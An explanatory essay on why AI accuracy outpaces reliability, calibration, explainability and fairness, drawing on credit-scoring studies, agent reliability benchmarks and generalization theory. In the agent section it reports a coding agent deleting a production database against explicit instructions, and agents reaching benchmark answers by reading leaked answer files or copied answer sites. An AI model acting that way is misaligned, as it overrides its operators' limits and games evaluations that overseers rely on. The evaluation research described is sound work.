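# Why the reliability, explainability and fairness of AI lag behind its use, and what basic theory could add

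## How AI models are made, and what is asked of them beyond accuracy

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into an output, such as a label, a next word or a probability. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by fitting the function to data, so developers do not choose them by hand. Developers then compare models mostly by their accuracy on cases not used in training.

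People who depend on a model usually want more from it than accuracy. A bank that uses one to score loan applications needs to know whether it will still work next year, and how far to trust a predicted 30 percent risk of default (failure to repay). An applicant the bank rejects may want to know why. A regulator may ask whether women pay more than men who are equally likely to repay. All these demands arise in credit scoring, where they are fairly easy to measure because the output is a single probability and the bank later learns which borrowers defaulted.

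### The training loop

Many current models, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are functions made of layers of simple operations, each layer working on the output of the one before. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network and its training in terms of architecture, data, task (the objective) and learning rule.

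The architecture is the form of the function before training, written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the full list of parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model this way in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, and note that Newton's law of gravity is then also a model. A neural network differs from Newton's law mainly in size.

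The data pair inputs with known answers, here past applications with a record of whether each borrower repaid. A default is a practical proxy for credit risk but does not directly measure creditworthiness, as Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues note in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026).

The objective, or loss, is a number L(θ) that measures how badly the outputs fit the answers. For loans a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over all borrowers. The learning rule then changes the parameters so that the loss falls:

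θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of parameters after t steps. For each parameter, the gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Training starts from random values and repeats the step many times.

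A model with one parameter, w, can illustrate a step. Let x be the loan divided by the applicant's yearly income, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) the predicted probability of default. A borrower with x = 1 has defaulted. At w = 0, the prediction is p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The gradient is (p − 1)x = −0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 0 to 0.05. The predicted probability rises to 0.512 and the loss falls to 0.668. A network makes the same kind of adjustment to all its parameters at once.

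Training error is the rate of mistakes on the data used to set a model's parameters. Test error is the rate on cases held back from training, and a model generalizes if it does well on new cases from the same source. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used 26,064 consumer loan applications for training and 6,517 for testing. Its model combines a neural network with four collections of decision trees. These collections learn by adding trees one after another instead of adjusting weights, but training and test error have the same meaning for the combined model. On the test applications, the model missed 364 of 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 of 5,095 good borrowers, a test error of 6.2 percent, compared with 22 percent for a rule that predicts repayment for everyone.

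The people who train a network can record every weight (most of its parameters are weights), every gradient and every value of the loss, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes deeply nested nonlinear functions with millions, if not trillions, of parameters. A simple linear scorecard has one coefficient for income, which anyone can read, but a network combines income with everything else about the applicant in thousands of intermediate sums, so no single number measures income's effect.

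Secrecy is a separate obstacle for outsiders. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that a company keeps secret. A company can end the secrecy by publishing the function's parameters, but that would not make the function any simpler.

### Reliability and calibration

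A model is reliable if it behaves consistently, keeps working when conditions change, signals when it is likely to fail and limits the harm when it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering and applied them to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends them to ordinary classifiers such as a loan model. A fixed scoring function is consistent almost by definition because it always gives the same application the same score, but a chatbot that drafts lending decisions may not be. Robustness is harder to achieve, since it requires that a slightly misreported income not change the result much. Rabanser and colleagues treat all four dimensions as independent of capability, so a modest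 system can be highly reliable within its limits while a far more capable one is unreliable.

Calibration belongs to the third dimension, the signalling of likely failure. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among applicants to whom a calibrated loan model assigns a 20 percent risk of default, about 20 in 100 default. To measure calibration, analysts sort cases into bins by predicted probability and calculate the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed rate. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for perfect calibration.

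Calibration is easily confused with discrimination, which here means the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones, not prejudice. A model that predicts the average default rate for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Halving all of a good model's probabilities ruins its calibration but does not change its ranking.

Pratama and Tseng's model ranks borrowers well, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated and unstable. Given a random defaulter and a random good borrower from the test set, the model scores the defaulter as riskier about 95 times in 100. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing gives 0.5. The model's calibration error was 0.117, above the researchers' own limit of 0.05. Random changes of about 1 percent to the inputs moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 33 in the worst case. Both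 problems matter to a lender that uses the probability to set interest rates, and AUC scores don't show either of them.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is the broad demand that people can get an account of why a model gave its output. There are two ways to meet this demand, and Rudin makes the same distinction between them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, such as one that assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for a score. A model is interpretable by design if its developers constrained its form so that people can follow the actual computation, as with a short list of rules or a scorecard with a few whole-number points.

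"Interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meanings in the field, so readers have to check which sense an author intends. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" only for a model's structure and "explainability" only for the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

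An accurate model can come with a wrong explanation. Pratama and Tseng used two post-hoc methods to compute how much each input influenced a score, then had a small language model turn the strongest influences into a written justification for the loan officer. In one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the predicted risk of default was 94 percent. The justification attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business purpose, although the post-hoc methods had scored all three as lowering it. It left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest influence. This single documented failure doesn't show how often such errors occur, but the text was fluent and would have passed a casual review.

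Transparency is openness about how a system was built, what it does and what its limits are. It concerns an organisation's conduct as much as the mathematics. A lender could be transparent by publishing every weight of a neural network, yet leave the model just as hard to follow. It could also publish a simple scorecard that overcharges women. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that accuracy and fairness are difficult to establish in an opaque one.

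### Fairness

A fairness criterion is a condition on how a model's decisions or errors may differ between groups of people. There are many such criteria, and a model can meet one while violating another. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform. US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in credit decisions, and the platform's model used neither, so it met the criterion of blindness. The platform shared the model's input variables but not its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own blind model on those variables. Their model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Consistent with this, loans to women earned a yearly return of 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women were paying too much for their actual risk.

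Adding race and gender to the model brought its predictions into line with observed defaults in every group. It barely changed how well the model ranked borrowers overall (the AUC was 0.667 instead of 0.665), so a developer looking only at AUC would have had no reason to prefer either version. The platform estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses and their gender from first names, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Pratama and Tseng's data had no race or gender fields. Their model passed a test of equal error rates, but only for groups such as people with high incomes, and they warn against reading the result as evidence about discrimination.

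### Distribution shift

All these measurements describe a model's behavior on particular cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a model on and those it is applied to in use. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, define it for lending as any change over time in the joint distribution of applicants' characteristics and their outcomes.

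The change can be in who applies or in what the same facts about a person imply. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) analyses mortgage data in which these two changes had opposite effects on the default rate. The rate fell from 2.88 percent to 0.58 percent between 2006 and 2010 because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants. Over the same years, the risk at a given credit score rose for borrowers who scored below 706.

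Shift can also damage one property of a model without damaging another. Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The models ranked the later borrowers by risk just as well as the earlier ones, though they ranked neither group very well (AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.66). But their predicted probabilities of default were now off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. The default rate in the data had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent, and the models still reflected the old rate. It is unclear whether borrowers had really become riskier, since the data set leaves out unresolved loans, which may have distorted the later years.

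### What basic theory can supply

A test measures how one model performs on one set of cases. The aim of basic theory, meaning the mathematics and science of how models learn in general, is to establish results that hold across more models and cases.

Some of these are worst-case guarantees, which are proved statements that hold for every case within stated assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, is a simple example. For a model fixed before the test and n independent test cases, it implies that, with at least 95 percent probability, the measured error rate is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true rate in the population the cases came from. For 6,517 applications, that is 1.7 percentage points. The inequality requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it doesn't cover applicants from a different population. More informative guarantees tend to be harder to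 get. According to Nguyen, the classical bounds on how well networks generalize are loose, and formal verification, which proves that a system obeys a specification, is difficult to scale to modern architectures.

Average-case theory predicts typical, measurable behaviour but does not bound the worst case. The best-known examples are scaling laws, formulas that describe how a network's loss falls as a power law in computing power, data or parameters. Developers can use them to estimate the final loss of a large training run before paying for it, but not to check whether an individual applicant's score is right. Learning mechanics, the theory of training that Simon and colleagues propose, is also an average-case theory.

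An impossibility result proves that no method can meet certain demands together. Suppose a lender wants scores that are calibrated within each of two groups and have the same average in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its default rate. If the rates are 15 and 23 percent, the averages must differ, however much data the lender has. The conflict that Coots and colleagues found is weaker, because they measured it at one lender and say that a blind model need not always be miscalibrated.

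### Built in, or checked afterwards

Developers can pursue any of these properties at two points. They can build a property in by changing one of the four ingredients before or during training. For example, a constraint on the architecture can ensure that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. A change to the objective can promote fairness. *findr* (2026), a credit model, adds a penalty that grows with the distance between different groups' score distributions, so that the learning rule reduces both prediction error and group differences. If default rates differ between groups, reducing that distance to zero would worsen calibration within the groups, for the reason just given.

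The alternative is to finish the model first and then test it, explain it or correct its outputs. Rahman and Tabassum's experiments on 1.35 million loans compare the two approaches. Recalibration passes the finished model's scores through a correction curve and leaves their ranking essentially unchanged, while retraining resets the parameters and can change the ranking as well. Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, while the AUC stayed at 0.608. Yearly retraining reached a similar calibration error and raised the AUC to 0.661, but the researchers set its cost per update at five times that of recalibration.

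Correcting a model's outputs after training can achieve a good deal, although Rudin and others argue that models for high-stakes uses should have the desired properties built in. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system, such a correction cut the calibration error from 0.286 to 0.059 without changing the underlying model. But it could not add information that the model lacked, and the average squared gap between prediction and outcome was still only about 4 percent smaller than if every applicant had been given the same average risk.

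## Why test scores improve faster than reliability

Developers improve models mostly by trial and error. They change the architecture, data, objective or learning rule, train a new version and test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. If the score goes up, they keep the change, and after many rounds they deploy the version with the highest score. This method appeals to developers in large part because they don't need to know why a change helped.

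Selecting models by benchmark score directly improves only what the benchmark measures. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a loan model that differ in accuracy and in a property nobody measures, such as how steady the predictions are when an applicant slightly misstates their income. If the two properties are jointly normal across versions with correlation r, the most accurate version will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average in accuracy, and its expected advantage in steadiness will be 2.5r standard deviations. With r = 0.2, the expected gain in steadiness is a fifth of the gain in accuracy, measured in standard deviations. With r = 0, steadiness isn't expected to improve, and with a negative r it is expected to get worse.

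The search does much less harm to the score itself. If the team fixes 1,000 candidates before the test and picks the best, Hoeffding's inequality still puts the winner's measured error rate on 6,517 loan applications within 2.9 percentage points of its true rate, compared with 1.7 for a single model. This assurance is weaker if developers use each test result to design the next candidate. A benchmark score can therefore remain a reasonable measure of accuracy through a long search, but it doesn't measure steadiness, calibration or fairness. Some scoring rules also penalise a wrong answer no more than a blank, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

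### Equally good models

Selection by score matters more because models with the same score often behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

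They began with an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β − 1/D)t), where t is the time in days, β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day, and D is how many days an infection lasts. Early case counts can be used to estimate the difference β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. If the difference is 0.1, the data fit both β = 0.2 with ten-day infections and β = 0.35 with four-day infections. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 15 percent with the ten-day infection and 4.5 percent with the four-day infection. A forecaster who checked only the fit to early cases would have no reason to prefer either forecast.

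A neural network has millions of parameters, compared with two in the epidemic model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The copies' scores were almost identical on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones. Scores also varied more among networks that detect diabetic eye disease when the images came from a type of camera absent from their training data. A new seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, so models from separate teams are likely to differ more.

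Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the comparison in 2001. Formally, the set contains every model f whose loss satisfies L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where L* is the lowest loss among the models considered and ε is a small tolerance.

Models with the same test score can disagree even on the test data. Pratama and Tseng's loan model made 404 mistakes on 6,517 applications. Another model with 404 mistakes could make all of them on different applicants, and the two models would then disagree about 808 people. The two versions of the lending model that Coots and colleagues compared, with and without race and gender, were a pair of this kind. Developers can pick a simpler or fairer model from those that score equally well, but they leave the choice to chance if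 they look only at the score.

### Fifteen agents, run again and again

Research on AI agents provides detailed evidence of the gap's size. In a study for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Failures of apparently capable agents prompted the work. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite being explicitly told not to make such changes.

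The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the known one. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

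Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail at random. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half succeed. Two agents with the same accuracy of 80 percent can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of every task has a consistency of 0.6², or 0.36, while an agent that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the others has a consistency of 1.

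Suppose two AI agents each complete 80 percent of tasks on average. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80 percent and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of success each time it attempts any task. Once a company knows which tasks the steady agent fails, it can give them to staff, but it would have to check all of the erratic agent's work. On a randomly chosen task, the erratic agent has a 33 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵), compared with 80 percent for the steady agent. However, some developers report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. With five attempts, the erratic agent scores 99.97 percent on that measure and the steady agent still scores 80 percent, so the less reliable agent looks much better.

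### Accuracy against reliability

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier than the open web does, though they don't rule out other causes.

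The published rates of improvement come from the February 2026 preprint, which covered 14 models. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by causaLens, a company that sells AI agents, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, and reliability by 0.03, a seventh as fast. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) also gives a ratio of one-seventh, but for the customer-service benchmark, and gives one-half for GAIA, the general benchmark. The study found the weaker gains on GAIA, so Kahn probably swapped the two ratios. The researchers have since corrected a formula and added models, so these rates are only a rough guide.

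Accuracy and reliability are only loosely related in the current scores. On the GAIA page of Princeton University's *Benchmark* listings, an agent with 25.7 percent accuracy and another with 76.2 percent both have an overall reliability of 0.82. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 13 to 79 percent, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85.

The average hides large differences among the twelve metrics. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging does not obscure rare but serious failures.

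| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of a task | Modest at best, little progress |
| Consistency | Types of action | How often each kind of action occurs in each run | Fairly high |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run | Clearly lower than for types of action |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and calls across runs | Erratic, especially on GAIA |
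| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures | Near the ceiling |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed formats | Near the ceiling |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions | Wide differences, modest recent gains |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | Clear improvement |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on solved and on failed tasks | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
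| Predictability | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome | Better on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule | Clear improvement |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are | Mostly low to moderate |

Calibration and compliance improved most clearly. The researchers suspect that developers trained for both on purpose, but the companies keep their training methods secret. If the researchers are right, the properties that improved are the ones developers had begun to target, which fits selection by score.

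Agents became better calibrated but gained little ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Like a loan model that predicts the average default rate for everyone, an agent that reports the same confidence after every task can be well calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists a discrimination score of 0.567 for that model, where random guessing gives 0.5. The improvement on τ-bench therefore started from a very low level, and most models' confidence there still carried almost no information about which tasks had failed.

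The agents scored high on coping with faults partly because the test was mild. The test program made a tool call fail with a probability of 20 percent, but then retried it up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in a lasting fault. Rewording the tasks affected the agents more. On GAIA, the agent most sensitive to rewording kept only 66 percent of its original accuracy when the tasks were written with the abbreviations and typos of ordinary users, although their meaning stayed the same.

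Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones but often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model can find more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run.

### Errors in the measurement

The consistency formula in the study's first version contained an error. The formula divided the variance of a task's outcomes by p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers calculated the variance of the outcomes with the formula for estimating a wider population's variance from a sample, which gives a result larger by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the consistency formula gave −0.25, which the software raised to 0.

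The old measure amounted to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three in five, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the preprint, had reported consistency scores from 0.30 to 0.75. The corrected scores on GAIA run from 0.58 to 0.84. The original formula probably accounts for part of why the first scores were so low, though the models and the test program changed too.

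An agent can score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. This is why the least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9 percent, has a consistency of 0.84, as high as any other agent's. The overall reliability score also depends partly on accuracy. Its predictability component is the Brier score, defined here as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise with accuracy even if its confidence remained useless. This makes the slow rise of overall reliability more striking.

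The researchers also found three ways for an agent to reach GAIA's answers without solving the tasks. Each task's input folder also contained a file with the correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed to the agent that it was taking a known test. And many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the questions and answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name and blocked common copies. They also fixed faults that had lowered scores, including a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The gap between accuracy and reliability remained after these changes.

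Anyone who uses GAIA risks leaks of this kind, because its validation answers are public. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's study of its own agent, describes searching 803 stored runs for the addresses of pages known to contain answers. The company released the flagged runs so that outsiders could judge whether the agent had used a page or only come across it. If looking up answers raises the score, developers who keep whatever raises it can select for that behaviour without noticing.

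Wrong answer keys also distort reliability scores. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that predictability scores rose for almost every agent after the researchers dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks. The comment asks NIST to warn evaluators about this problem and advise them not to treat a single run as proof that an agent can do a task reliably.

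### Could the gap close by itself?

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

Accuracy might also become so high that the remaining failures no longer matter, however unpredictable they are. The consistency formula supports this up to a point, because an agent with average accuracy a cannot have a consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99 percent accuracy. But an agent that processes 1,000 refunds a day at that accuracy still makes about ten mistakes a day that someone has to find. Researchers argue that unattended, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and in early 2026 they doubted that agents built on language models were on track to reach it.

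Finally, reliability may be rising fast enough in absolute terms even though accuracy is rising faster. A straight line through their early data reaches 100 percent reliability in three years. They distrust this projection because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99, though they acknowledge that this is a guess.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why the choice of scaffold could matter. It traces the causes of 56 failures on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Agents in one scaffold tended to report the wrong quantity, while those in another more often ran out of time or failed to install the software they needed.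 Accuracy on CORE-Bench had become too high to separate the best agents, so the researchers used the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues to keep the benchmark useful.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were released after the preprint's cut-off and provide a test of its conclusion. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest of the four dates from May 2026, so it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for later models.

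### The alchemy dispute

Researchers were arguing about this way of working long before they had agents to test. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but for systems that affect health care or public debate, he wanted simple experiments and theorems that would establish why a technique works.

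Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that practice has often preceded theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought insisting on theory first had also done harm. Much of the field had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, because it could not prove that training them would work.

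One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that speeds up training by rescaling the signals between a network's layers. Its inventors had said it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made the distribution unstable again, and the networks still trained well. They found that the technique makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The episode supports both men, because developers used the technique successfully without understanding it, as LeCun would expect, but many also repeated a mistaken explanation for three years.

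LeCun's examples fit accuracy better than reliability. Anyone who looked through a telescope could see whether it worked, but a lender can't tell from a loan model's test score how the model will behave when the economy changes. Underspecification means that another model with the same score may behave differently. Developers still rely on such scores partly because, as Nguyen's 2026 paper on rigor in AI implies, they often have no usable proof to use instead.

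Rabanser and colleagues take a position between the two men. They propose to measure the behaviour of AI agents now and develop the formal theory alongside, because reliability as engineers traditionally define it, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, can't yet be calculated for agents. The calculation requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions, and none of these exists yet for agents. They note that software engineers also counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mathematical models of how reliability grows during testing.

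## Why classical theory does not explain why large networks generalize

Rahimi wanted theorems that establish why a technique works, and learning theory has included theorems about generalization since Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work in 1971. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's true error, which is its error rate in the whole population the training data came from. Theorists calculate the bound from the training error and a measure of the model's complexity. For large neural networks, most of these bounds are vacuous, meaning so loose that a model that guesses would also satisfy them.

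### The simplest bound

Suppose a training procedure picks one model from a finite collection H, which the developers fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here |H| is the number of models in the collection, n is the number of training examples drawn independently from the population, and δ (delta) is the accepted probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

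Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model fixed in advance. The probability that the model's true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The inequality does not apply directly to a trained model, because training selects the model for its low error on the same examples. The bound therefore covers every model in H at once. The probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than t is at most |H|e^(−2nt²), the sum of the bounds for the individual models. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root. The same reasoning produced the margin of 2.9 percentage points for the best of 1,000 loan models.

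The bound depends only on the logarithm of |H|, so it can be useful for large collections, but those of neural networks are too large. A network with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^3,200,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 2.2 billion. With 1.2 million training examples, roughly the size of the ImageNet collection of photographs, the added term is about 30, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

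The added term shrinks a great deal if the trained network can be compressed. Suppose the developers fix a file format in advance and the trained network then fits into 100 kilobytes. H now needs to contain only the 2^800,000 models that such files can describe, and the added term falls to 0.48. That is informative for ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, but useless for a yes-or-no loan decision, where a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

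A test set gives a much tighter bound. For one finished model tested on 50,000 fresh cases, ln|H| is zero, and with 95 percent confidence the true error is at most 0.55 percentage points above the measured error.

| Models the guarantee must cover | Examples | Added term at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All settings of 100 million 32-bit parameters | 1.2 million, training | 30 |
| All settings of 100 million 4-bit parameters | 1.2 million, training | 11 |
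| All files of 100 kilobytes | 1.2 million, training | 0.48 |
| All files of 1 kilobyte | 1.2 million, training | 0.05 |
| One finished model | 50,000, test | 0.0055 |

Developers can therefore measure accuracy on familiar data without any theory, and a bound calculated from the training data rarely adds to that measurement. Theory could be more useful for problems that an ordinary test set misses, such as rare failures and distribution shift, or for explaining why training produces models that generalize at all. Most research on generalization bounds for neural networks has aimed to explain generalization.

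### Networks that memorize random labels

A well-known experiment showed that the problem with classical theory was more than loose bounds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one, so that one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship", and retrained the same networks with the same learning rate and other settings. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them.

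One network with 1.65 million parameters classified all the training pictures correctly, whether it was trained on real labels or random ones. On test pictures, it scored 86 percent after training on the real labels and 9.8 percent after training on the random ones, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a few times longer than training on real ones.

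A bound that depends only on the network's architecture and the number of examples has the same value whether the labels are real or random. With random labels the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the real labels too, and it cannot explain why the actual gap there was only 14. The same objection applies to bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, two classical refinements of counting models. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a collection of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is the collection's average ability to fit random labels, which the experiment tested almost directly.

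Many researchers credited regularization for this generalization. Regularization techniques discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, a penalty on large weights and the random cropping of pictures, the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy fell only from 89 to 86 percent. On ImageNet, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 78 to 60 percent, which is still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Regularization helps, but networks can generalize without it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

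### Double descent

Statistics textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because small models miss real patterns and large ones also fit the noise in their training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) found that the curve continues past the U. Their simplest model was a weighted sum of N random wave functions, and they fitted only the weights, using 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST.

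As N grew, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough weights to fit every training digit exactly but did no better than guessing on new digits. Beyond the peak the error fell again, below the lowest point of the U. The researchers named this pattern double descent. They found a similar curve for a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits, which began to fit its data exactly at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of training digit and category.

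The proposed explanation concerns the size of the weights. At the peak, essentially one set of weights fits all the data, and it usually contains very large values that make the output swing wildly between training points. With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Adding functions widens the choice, so the smallest norm keeps falling. In a demonstration with ten data points, the norm, adjusted for the number of functions, was 695 with 40 functions and 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 was much smoother.

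A bound based on the number of parameters therefore gets worse over the same range where the actual error improves. Small weights can't be the full explanation either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a related method and found that preprocessing the images raised the norm of the weights from 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Belkin and colleagues also observed double descent in collections of decision trees, so it is not specific to neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces earlier observations back to 1989.

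### The limits of uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to make the classical approach work by shrinking H to the networks that training reaches, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their proofs still relied on uniform convergence, which means showing that training error and true error are close for every model in H at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found two problems with relying on uniform convergence.

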